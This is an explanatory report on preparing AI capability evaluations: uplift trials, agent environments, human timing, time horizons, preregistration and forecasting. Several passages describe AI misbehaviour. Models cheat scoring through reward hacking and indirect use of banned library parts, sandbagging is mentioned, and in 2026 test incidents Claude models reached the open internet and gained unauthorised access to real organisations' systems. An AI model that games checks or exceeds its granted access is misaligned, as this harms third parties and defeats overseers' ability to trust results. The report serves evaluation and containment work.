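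METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a short trial. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing model) run faster. They randomly assigned each person to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

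The design suits a short review because the researchers could prepare the script without either model. Running time is also an objective score that they can read at any point in the eight hours, so they could find when one group reached the other's final result. However, the speed-up compares two models and doesn't measure how people would have done without AI. It also comes from a single task, and Fable 5 might help much less with research that involves choosing a question or interpreting a messy result. Adding participants would only make the estimate for that one script more precise.

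Using an older model as the comparison also avoids a recruitment problem that METR met in earlier work. In a trial with data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial in August, but by early 2026 its staff no longer trusted the data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) suggested shorter, more intensive experiments as one remedy, possibly with higher pay.

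### Reusing earlier comparison groups

If people used Opus 4.6 on a fixed task in the spring, evaluators might hope to give the same task to a group with a new model in the autumn and compare the two groups. Medical statisticians call the earlier group a non-concurrent control. Platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group, can have such controls because they add treatments over time. When a treatment joins late, researchers have to decide whether to compare it with control patients who enrolled before it was available.

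If the comparison data are collected early, other things can change before the new model is tested. Randomisation makes two groups alike, apart from chance differences, only if each participant could have been assigned to either. Patients who enrol in a medical trial a year later may be less ill or receive better general care, and researchers may then wrongly attribute their better results to the new treatment. In an uplift trial, people may have become better at working with AI. Suppose a spring group averages 50 with the old model and an autumn group averages 65 with the new one. If the autumn group would have averaged 60 with the old model, the new model added 5 points, but comparing the two groups gives 15.

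METR's pay cut was another such change, because it altered the kind of developer who took part. A control group allowed to use only the web is also hard to keep constant, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. A few months may therefore matter as much in an AI trial as several years do in some areas of medicine.

Still, the attraction of earlier groups is real when a review is short. Suppose evaluators can find only twenty participants in time, and let σ be the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how much they vary. The standard error of the difference between two groups, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

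σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. With ten people on each model, it is 0.45σ. If all twenty use the new model and evaluators compare them with 100 people from earlier trials, it falls to 0.24σ. But the formula covers only chance. It leaves out the bias from changes over time, which would stay the same size even with a thousand earlier participants.

Evaluators could give the old model to a few of the twenty participants and check whether they score like the earlier group. With five people, the standard error of that comparison is 0.46σ, so the check would usually miss a shift of half a standard deviation. Statisticians can also estimate the trend over time and subtract it, but they generally have to assume that it affects every group equally. That assumption is doubtful here, because someone who has learned to manage AI agents may gain more from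 a new model than from an old one.

When enough participants are available, an earlier group saves only the cost of testing the second group. It saves no time, because people can use the old and new models during the same days. Evaluators are therefore better off using earlier groups to plan the size of a trial and find faults in the task, then randomising people between the two models once access begins. If too few people are available for that, an earlier group can still support a claim about a very large effect, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model falls just above or below a threshold.

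Baselines on expert questions stay accurate longer, because a virologist working without the web would probably do about as well this year as last. If the virologists could search the web, evaluators should record the date and what the search tools could do, then repeat a sample of the measurements before relying on the old baseline.

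## Building agent environments in advance

Like an expert question, an agent environment needs clear wording and a correct answer. It also needs a working computer system, and a fault anywhere in that system can invalidate a result. Some of the most expensive steps in building an environment, such as paying professionals to spend days on one task, would not fit into a review window.

### The parts of an environment

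METR's two main collections of environments are HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench began with seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes an HCAST task as a set of written instructions, starting files (usually code, data and documentation) and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. Every task can be solved by typing commands and editing text.

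Some environments also imitate online services. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, has 22 mock services, including email and a calendar. Each of its 200 tasks simulates about a month of someone's life. The builders scripted 7,453 events for these tasks and wrote 12,261 scoring checks, a median of 58 per task. The events have to be consistent, because a message that contradicts the calendar could make a good assistant look careless.

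The environment's builder also decides which tools and permissions the model gets. The tools might be a command line and a web browser, and the permissions determine which files, accounts and machines the model can use them on. Too few permissions can make the task impossible, for example if the model can't install a program it needs. If the permissions are too broad, the model may be able to open the scoring program and read the answers.

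Builders often run a task in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files, and restrict or remove the container's network connection to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside the test. The environment should also log every command and result, because reviewers can't tell from a score alone whether the model did the task or exploited the scoring.

### One task from idea to approval

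One of HCAST's longer tasks takes skilled people about eight hours. The model gets a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data, and has to make it 30 times faster without changing what it does. To do this, the model has to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip.

A team considering a task in which a model writes fast programs for graphics chips would first ask what success would show. AI researchers need such programs, so a model that can write them might speed up AI development. The team would also check that nobody has published a solution and that the task is a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since different people could solve them separately.

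The team then has to make the instructions exact enough to score the model's work against. "Thirty times faster" means little until the team specifies the chip, the data and the number of timed runs, and "without changing what it does" requires a list of functions to check. The scoring program could run the old and new versions on data the model has not seen. It should allow tiny differences in their outputs, because calculations on different chips can disagree in the last digits.

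Next, the team should write solutions that cheat in the ways a model might, such as dropping a rarely used function, storing the answers for the sample data or tampering with the timer, and confirm that each one fails. Automatic checks won't catch everything, though. One RE-Bench task bans certain components of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and models have used them indirectly in ways that the scoring program can't detect. METR's researchers judged that cheating had not meaningfully affected their results, but a person has to read the solutions to a task like that.

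A colleague who did not build the task then attempts it from the written instructions alone. If the colleague has to ask what something means, the instructions need another draft. METR had people complete every task in its original suite at least once to confirm that each could be done. Some of these attempts were by its own staff, which METR excluded from its official human timings.

The team then runs the task on older models and reads the logs, mainly to check whether the software works. A small trial can check this for a whole collection of tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tests how reliably agents complete tasks of different lengths, tried its software on 19 tasks before expanding to 396. It then completed 23,392 of 23,760 planned runs.

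If the task passes, the team records the exact versions of the files, software and chip, since a newer chip alone could change the speed-up. The team then stores the task privately and checks it again after any change.

Evaluators should not use older models' results to choose which tasks to keep. The difficulty filter for *Humanity's Last Exam* kept questions that models failed, and so let faulty ones through. METR's researchers avoided this problem with their shortest tasks, which are software decisions that take people less than a minute. They wrote 71 of these before running any model on them, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

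### Timing people

METR times people on its tasks, and recruits them mainly through its staff's professional networks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the conditions. Recruits need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and must pass a qualifying task. They work in the same container as the model, with the same instructions. They may use the web but not AI assistants, and METR records their screens. It pays them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for success and speed.

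A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. For two people who took two hours and eight hours, this is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, because one very slow person affects it less than they would an ordinary average. In RE-Bench, everyone instead gets eight hours to achieve the best score they can, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR let these people use AI tools, which may have raised the standard.

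These times feed directly into the time horizon. METR fits a curve to each model's results in which the probability of success on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If every human time were twice too long, the horizon would also come out twice too long.

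For the original suite, METR collected more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Almost all of those hours went into 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, which averaged about four and a half hours each, and 286 of which succeeded. At METR's rates, base pay alone would be between $126,000 and $253,000.

The success rate is low partly because METR paid more for success and speed, so people could earn more by making a quick guess or by giving up on a hard task and moving to an easier one. If METR's researchers calculated a time horizon for these people as they do for models, it would be only about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low.

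Long tasks cost more because each attempt takes longer and fewer attempts succeed. People succeeded less than half the time on many of METR's longer tasks. If a team wants completion times from four successful attempts at a 16-hour task, and half of all attempts succeed, it needs about eight attempts. That is 128 hours if the failures take as long as the successes, which costs $6,400 to $12,800 in base pay. Thirty such tasks would cost $192,000 to $384,000. With more money, a team can have more people work at once, but each person still needs two full working days, or a month for a 160-hour task.

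A single timing is also unreliable. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the spread of individual times implies that 80% of successful attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. With n successful attempts, the factor is roughly

e^(1.28 × 0.78/√n),

which is 2.7 for one attempt, 2.0 for two and 1.6 for four. When nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. One timed attempt is therefore only a modest improvement on an informed guess, and most of the benefit comes from the second, third and fourth. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR typically gets about four attempts per task, but some of them fail.

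Other errors bias estimates of task length in different directions. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for them raises models' horizons by 28–47%. Random error makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length. METR's note suggests that correcting this could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to 60% is possible.

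Who does the work matters even more. METR asked contractors to fix problems in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The contractors had the skills but did not know the code. METR therefore treats a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer.

These errors distort a trend less than they distort a single measurement. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an evaluator deciding whether a new model has passed an eight-hour threshold needs the lengths themselves to be right. Borrowing an environment seldom solves the problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) found clear human times for each level of difficulty in only one of about fifteen well-known agent tests.

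### METR's January 2026 revision

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. It needed longer tasks, so it released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026.

| | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| Tasks under a minute | 66 | 66 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with only an estimated length | About 20% | About 41% |
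| Software that runs the tasks | Vivaria | Inspect |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, so it changed or dropped 68 of the original 170 (40%) in about ten months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, describes the removed tasks as flawed. People had already completed all of these tasks for METR, so a suite that passes its checks still needs staff to maintain it.

By Tadepalli's count, METR has successfully timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 rely on estimates. Tasks this long matter most for a strong new model. The few long tasks also strongly affect the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the whole suite but about 7 hours without the 34 tasks that METR has made public, mostly because of the five RE-Bench tasks.

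METR also had to collect new results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds that the two data releases share 155 tasks, but only 1,707 of the 24,008 runs in the newer release also appear in the older one. Evaluators who change a test need to rerun older models on it before a new model arrives, so that they can compare the new model's results with earlier ones.

By the time METR assembled its first suite, OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR could not test them and ran the closest substitutes still available. METR added more long tasks when it revised the suite, but it already described the revised suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report.

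### What shared software saves

METR ran agent tasks on its own software, Vivaria, before replacing it with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. Inspect supplies parts that most environments need, such as model connections, standard tools, container support, and logs, so builders can spend their time on the task and its scoring.

A team that tests models from four developers in ten environments, each with its own software, has to write and maintain 40 connections between environments and models. With a shared framework, it needs only 14, one for each environment and one for each developer. To test a model from a fifth developer, the team then writes one new connection instead of ten.

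A shared framework also makes rehearsals more useful, because running an older model tests most of the code that the new model will use. It lets evaluators exchange environments without rewriting them for each other's software. Evaluators still have to do some work to set up an unreleased model, but the framework reduces it.

An error in shared software can affect every environment that uses it. Moving to a new framework can also change scores by itself, for example if it handles time limits or long outputs differently. A team should make the move between reviews and run several older models under both frameworks to check whether the results agree.

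### The cost of harder tests

Evaluators can enlarge a suite with little work by writing variants of existing tasks. HCAST, for instance, has a family of tasks about making crossword puzzles with different grid sizes. But a model that can solve one variant can probably solve the others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen variants together count as much as four unrelated tasks. To learn much more about a model, evaluators have to come up with new kinds of tasks.

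Evaluators building cybersecurity environments may also have to buy information about zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said his team would have to buy information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 per zero-day, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

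Buying twenty undisclosed software vulnerabilities would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of building any environments. The purchase could also suddenly lose much of its value, because once someone publishes a vulnerability, later models may learn about it from the web. While the evaluator keeps a vulnerability secret, everyone who uses the software remains exposed.

One frontier AI company dismissed Canal's concern and suggested that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That would avoid the purchase, but the model would probe systems whose owners had not agreed to a test.

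METR's researchers rate tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model works. The average HCAST task has about three of these features, and none has more than eight. Messier tasks would be better evidence about real jobs, but they are harder to score automatically, and when a task needs human marking, reviewers have to repeat that work for every new model.

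### Tests that reached real systems

Isolation failed in several cybersecurity tests in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

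Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environment to the open internet, so the models did not have to break out of anything. They were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests, which makes the barrier around them more important. A model with its safeguards on might refuse to attack a real system, but one without them will try to attack whatever it takes to be the target.

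The logs existed, but nobody found the problem in them for months. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. In August, its staff found that set while assembling transcripts for METR and discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious.

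All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its testing partners. Evaluators and developers can prevent such misunderstandings by agreeing in writing who controls the network and who checks it.

The check doesn't need an AI model. A short script inside the environment can try to reach a few outside addresses that belong to the team, and every attempt should fail. The team should run the script on the exact configuration it will use in the review, and again after every change. Reading the settings is not enough, because they may not do what their author intended.

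A script like this would probably not have prevented OpenAI's incident, since a barrier that stops a simple script may not stop a capable model that searches for a way out. Rehearsals with older models have the same weakness, because the new model may be better at escaping. Evaluators therefore also need monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Anthropic adopted real-time monitoring and stronger isolation after its incidents, according to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

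Some tests need a live internet connection. In August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. For these tests, evaluators have to decide beforehand which sites the model may use, block the rest and assign someone to monitor it.

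An isolation failure can also use up the review window. Anthropic halted all cybersecurity evaluations that could reach the internet while it examined its testing systems. If an external evaluator had to do the same during a review as short as AISI's three days with Opus 4.6, it would probably have no time left to test the model.

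## Fixing protocols, thresholds and analysis in advance

Once the questions and environments are ready, evaluators still have to decide how many times to run each test, which runs to throw out and what score would count as alarming. If they decide after seeing the results, they can steer the outcome toward what they want, often without meaning to. A developer may want an early release, for example, or a tester may want a striking finding.

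*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek et al., 2017) argues that people easily mistake an explanation made up to fit known results for a prediction that the results confirmed. The usual remedy in other sciences is pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods, thresholds and analysis before they see any results. Evaluators can write nearly all of this record before they get access to a new model, which also lets them have some long arguments before the review window opens.

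### What a registration contains

A good registration has enough detail for a stranger to run the evaluation and reach the same verdict. It lists the claim under test, the tasks, the number of runs, the effort allowed for elicitation, the rules for excluding runs, the statistical analysis, the score that triggers action and the people who decide. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) adds the exact wording of every prompt and a history of the pilot tests. For evaluators, the pilots are mostly rehearsals on older models. A team can reasonably try fifteen prompts in rehearsal and keep the best one, but it should tell readers about the other fourteen.

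Evaluators may not know which model they will test. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, recommend a selection rule precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies. In a pre-release review, the rule should also specify which checkpoint counts if the developer sends several.

Exclusion rules are worth setting in advance. Thomas and colleagues had decided to discard a model's results if more than half of its answers were unusable, for example because the software couldn't read them. Gemini 3.5 Flash then exceeded this limit on one of their two tasks in all 11 set-ups they tried. Without the rule, they would have had to decide what to do with its usable answers after seeing them.

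Here is an invented registration for one threshold, a model's ability to carry out a day's skilled hacking work.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | Working alone, the model can complete at least half of hacking tasks that take a professional about a day |
| Model | The last checkpoint to arrive by day 3, without its cybersecurity safeguards |
| Tasks | 40 private tasks, in the versions stored on a stated date |
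| Runs | 6 per task, 240 in all, with at most $50 of model use per run |
| Elicitation budget | Two engineers for three days on ten separate practice tasks, with no changes to prompts or tools afterwards |
| Exclusions | Repeat a run once if the environment crashes; drop a task if more than two of its runs still crash; count reward hacking as failure |
| Analysis | Average the runs of each task, then average the tasks |
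| Trigger | A score of 38% or more |
| Inconclusive result | A score below 38%, if fewer than 35 tasks remain or the model refuses in more than 5% of runs |
| Decision | The evaluator reports the score to the developer's safety committee within a day; at 38% or more, the committee delays release until outsiders have tested the safeguards |

The trigger is below 50% because forty tasks are only a sample of all such tasks. Suppose that in rehearsals the averages for individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the overall score is then

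0.4 / √40 ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 percentage points. A model that could really do half of all such tasks would score below 38% only about 3% of the time. The price is some false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 30% would reach the trigger about 10% of the time. With 160 tasks, the team could raise the trigger to 44% without missing dangerous models any more often. Running the same forty tasks more times would help much less, because most of the variation is between tasks.

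Suppose the model scores 41%. If nobody had recorded a trigger, the developer could point out that this is less than half, and the evaluator could reply that it is too close to half to be reassuring. Both would be right, and they would have at most a few days to settle the disagreement.

An external evaluator can commit itself to a verdict, but it can't make the last entry in the table binding, because only the developer can commit to delaying a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks the developer to state in its report what results would have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, whether it had registered this beforehand. In the standard's invented example, a developer raises its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model improving novices' performance by 30 percentage points and testers getting past its safeguards in 40% of attempts.

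The developer in that example sent its conditions to the British and American government institutes, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts in place of a public registration. Evaluators of dangerous abilities will often need to share their plans privately in this way, because a public plan could show attackers which skills matter and developers what to train for.

### Evidence from medicine, psychology and economics

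Evidence that registration changes results comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered and named their main outcome beforehand, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit.

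Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported success, which is close to the rate in the earlier trials.

This still compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the drop. They also discuss a decline in approvals of new heart drugs from about 1998, which is harder to dismiss because later trials may have had weaker treatments to test.

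Psychology has a stricter form of registration called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may exist because researchers prefer the format for ideas they doubt. Registered reports also prevent journals from rejecting a study for its dull results, so we can't tell from the gap how much effect the advance plan had by itself.

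A vague registration may do nothing to prevent p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and found no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered studies. Many registrations lacked the detail to constrain what researchers did with their data, but studies with a complete analysis plan had significantly less p-hacking. An evaluator who registers only an intention to test a model's hacking ability would therefore gain little.

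The lesson about detail should carry over to AI, but the bias may run in the opposite direction. Heart researchers hoped their treatments would work, and positive results became less common after registration began. A developer usually hopes its model will score below a danger threshold, so flexible choices, such as hurried elicitation or a loose rule for dropping tasks, would tend to lower scores. Registering tests of dangerous abilities might therefore make alarming results more common.

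The temptation to publish the best of many results is probably also greater with AI, because a researcher can rerun an experiment forty times in an afternoon, which a heart researcher can't do with a five-year trial. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Depending on the model, the prompt and other defensible choices, language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, but those same conditions make it easy to run many versions and pick one.

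External evaluators can't test a model before they receive it, so a plan dated before their access began is good evidence that the results did not shape it. The developer's own staff can't offer the same evidence because they work with the model throughout training.

### Pre-registered tests of AI models

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers who use a language model as a measuring tool register their plan, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. To test the idea, they chose two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews were AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was 0%. In the other, models compared the calories in two days of a person's food diary, and the second day was lower about half the time.

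They then looked for set-ups that produced false findings, defined as calling at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picking the second day at least 53% of the time. When they moved each such set-up to the next model released, the false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding with the previous model, only one did so with Grok.

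The diary figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each set-up covered only 100 diary pairs. A model choosing at random would pick the second day at least 53 times about 31% of the time. Many of the false findings were probably luck and would have vanished with fresh data. That is still a reason to preregister, since a researcher who reports only the lucky set-up misleads readers just as badly.

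*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked a file with its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before collecting its main data. Its software also checked the model's exact version after every call and stopped if the version had changed. But all three models were already available, so the lock gives weaker protection than one that predates the model.

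The closest case to a dangerous-capability evaluation is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with either a language model or only the internet to help them. The researchers registered the trial before participants began. They registered the statistical plan later, but before they learned who had been in which group. Evaluators who haven't finished their analysis plan when access starts can use similar blinding by having a colleague replace the models' names with codes until the plan is final, although a strong new model may be easy to recognise from its answers.

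None of these studies reviewed a frontier model before its release. Evaluators seem to register such reviews publicly very rarely, although some may have filed plans privately. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that would make this gap visible by recording whether a test's makers publicly registered its design before building it. This goes further than registering a plan to run a finished test.

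### How the choice of analysis changes a result

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves behind its time horizons. The old code penalised the square of the curve's steepness, which made the curves slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed on most tasks in the suite, so their curves fall to 50% only near the longest tasks, where data are scarce and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

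That was a plain error, but reasonable people could disagree about other parts of the analysis. METR tried several alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
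| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both of the last two changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row gives the model a better record but a shorter horizon. The standard method predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it fit a shallower curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR included this row to show the distortion and does not propose it as a method.

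Opus 4.6 would exceed an eight-hour threshold in the first two rows and fall below it in the other three. An evaluator who chose among these analyses after seeing the results could justify either verdict. But METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. The registration should therefore specify how the verdict depends on both the central estimate and the confidence interval.

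Pre-registration would not have caught METR's mistake, since the registered code would have contained it. Evaluators can look for such errors by simulating data for a model with a horizon of, say, ten hours, and checking whether their code returns ten hours on average. If they find a mistake after the results arrive, they can publish both versions, and the dated plan shows what they changed.

Evaluators can also use older models to choose between analysis methods. METR repeatedly hid one family of tasks, fitted curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The most accurate method gave every model's curve the same steepness. An evaluator could run this comparison months before a review and register the most accurate method.

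### Declaring the assumptions

A team can follow its plan exactly and still misjudge the danger if its evaluation tasks have little to do with the harm. To address this, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulation require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications.

Barnett and Thiergart list three main assumptions behind claims about an existing model: that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous ones, and that the elicitation was good enough to bring out the model's abilities. Claims about future models need more assumptions. For example, developers often plan to watch for precursor abilities, weaker skills they expect to see before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors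 come first, and early enough for someone to act.

Evaluators can write most of this list before they have access to the model, because it is about the tests. They can also record what would prove each assumption wrong. In the hacking example, the second assumption would be wrong if the model scored 10% on the forty tasks but broke into a realistic practice network using a method that none of the tasks covered.

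Barnett and Thiergart also propose a stopping rule that would let regulators halt development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They think several assumptions have no adequate justification at present, above all for harm from AI systems acting on their own. Applied strictly, the rule could therefore stop much frontier development now, whatever the test results. Supporters of a halt may welcome this, but it makes the whole proposal much harder to adopt. The published list of assumptions would be useful even without the stopping rule, because a reader who knows that a safety claim depends on good elicitation can ask how much elicitation the evaluators did.

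### Forecasting the results

Evaluators can also record the scores they expect. Suppose a developer's last three models scored 12%, 19% and 27% on the forty hacking tasks. The evaluators might forecast 35% for the next one, with an 80% chance that the score will be between 25% and 45%. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the model has roughly a one in three chance of reaching the 38% trigger, which is high enough to justify booking the people who would test its safeguards.

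Once the results arrive, the forecasts help the team decide which ones to investigate. A score of 36% needs only routine checks. A score of 70% could mean a real jump in ability, leaked tasks or reward hacking, and a score of 8% could mean a broken tool, poor elicitation or sandbagging. Someone should investigate either of these two scores the same day.

If a team predicts accurate 80% ranges for twenty tests, about four results will still fall outside their ranges by chance. The team should start by investigating the largest misses on the tests most closely tied to serious harm.

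Developers could help by publishing their own forecasts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to predict how much a model's performance might rise over the next three to six months with better elicitation, and when a model in the same family might reach a risk threshold. Forecasts can also guide effort before a review begins. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers early indicators of new abilities and ways to identify which training runs warrant more extensive evaluation.

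These forecasts are a poor reason to skip a test. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities a future model will have, and that a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as its supposed precursors. A score that matches the forecast can also be wrong, so reviewers should still read a sample of the transcripts behind it.

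### Unexpected behaviour

The main objection to a fixed protocol is that it covers only what its writers thought of. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may not know which abilities to look for, because a model learns from very different material than people do and might find routes to harm that no expert had considered. A team that spends its whole review carrying out a plan could record a reassuring score and miss the most important thing about the model.

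Vaccaro replies that registration doesn't forbid exploration. Researchers report their planned tests as confirmatory and everything else as exploratory, so readers can judge each accordingly. Researchers can also depart from the plan if they disclose and explain the change. Some changes can be part of the plan. For example, a team might register that it will switch to a harder reserve set if a model gets more than 90% of the questions right.

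This answers the objection about reporting, and it works especially well for dangerous abilities. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice system during an hour of improvised testing, it has shown that it can, and the developer should act on that even if nobody registered the test. If the model fails throughout that hour, the failures are only weak evidence of safety. Exploratory findings about how often a model does something need more caution, because a tester who tries fifty situations will probably find one in which the model seems unusually deceptive. The tester should then write down the new hypothesis and run that situation again with fresh examples, which may take only a few hours.

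The objection about time remains, because planned tests and exploration compete for the same days and people. Evaluators can use the registration to reserve part of the review for exploration, for example three days out of eight. In a review as short as AISI's three days with Opus 4.6, they would probably have to cut the planned part to one or two tests to leave any time for exploration.

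## Work that can begin only when the model is available

Evaluators who have prepared their tests and registered a plan still have to run the tests on the new model and interpret the results. METR's time horizon measurements take at least one to two weeks, although the 1,000 or so runs should take only about a day. METR does not break down the remaining days, but its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025, gives a good idea of how METR spends them.

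### Connecting the model and bringing out its ability

When METR connects a new model to its private tasks, the model's host must not store any of the data it receives, presumably so that the tasks can't leak. If the model's weights are public, METR staff first have to find a hosting company that meets this condition and runs the model correctly.

Small differences between interfaces can matter. Codex-Max's interface could not return several candidate replies to a single request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) for each action. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit yet at the time. A rehearsal on an older model would have revealed the problem only if that model used the same interface.

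METR keeps the practice tasks it uses for elicitation separate from the tasks that count towards the score. Prompts adjusted on the scored tasks would partly fit those particular tasks, making the score too high. The scaffolds METR can choose from include developers' own coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result.

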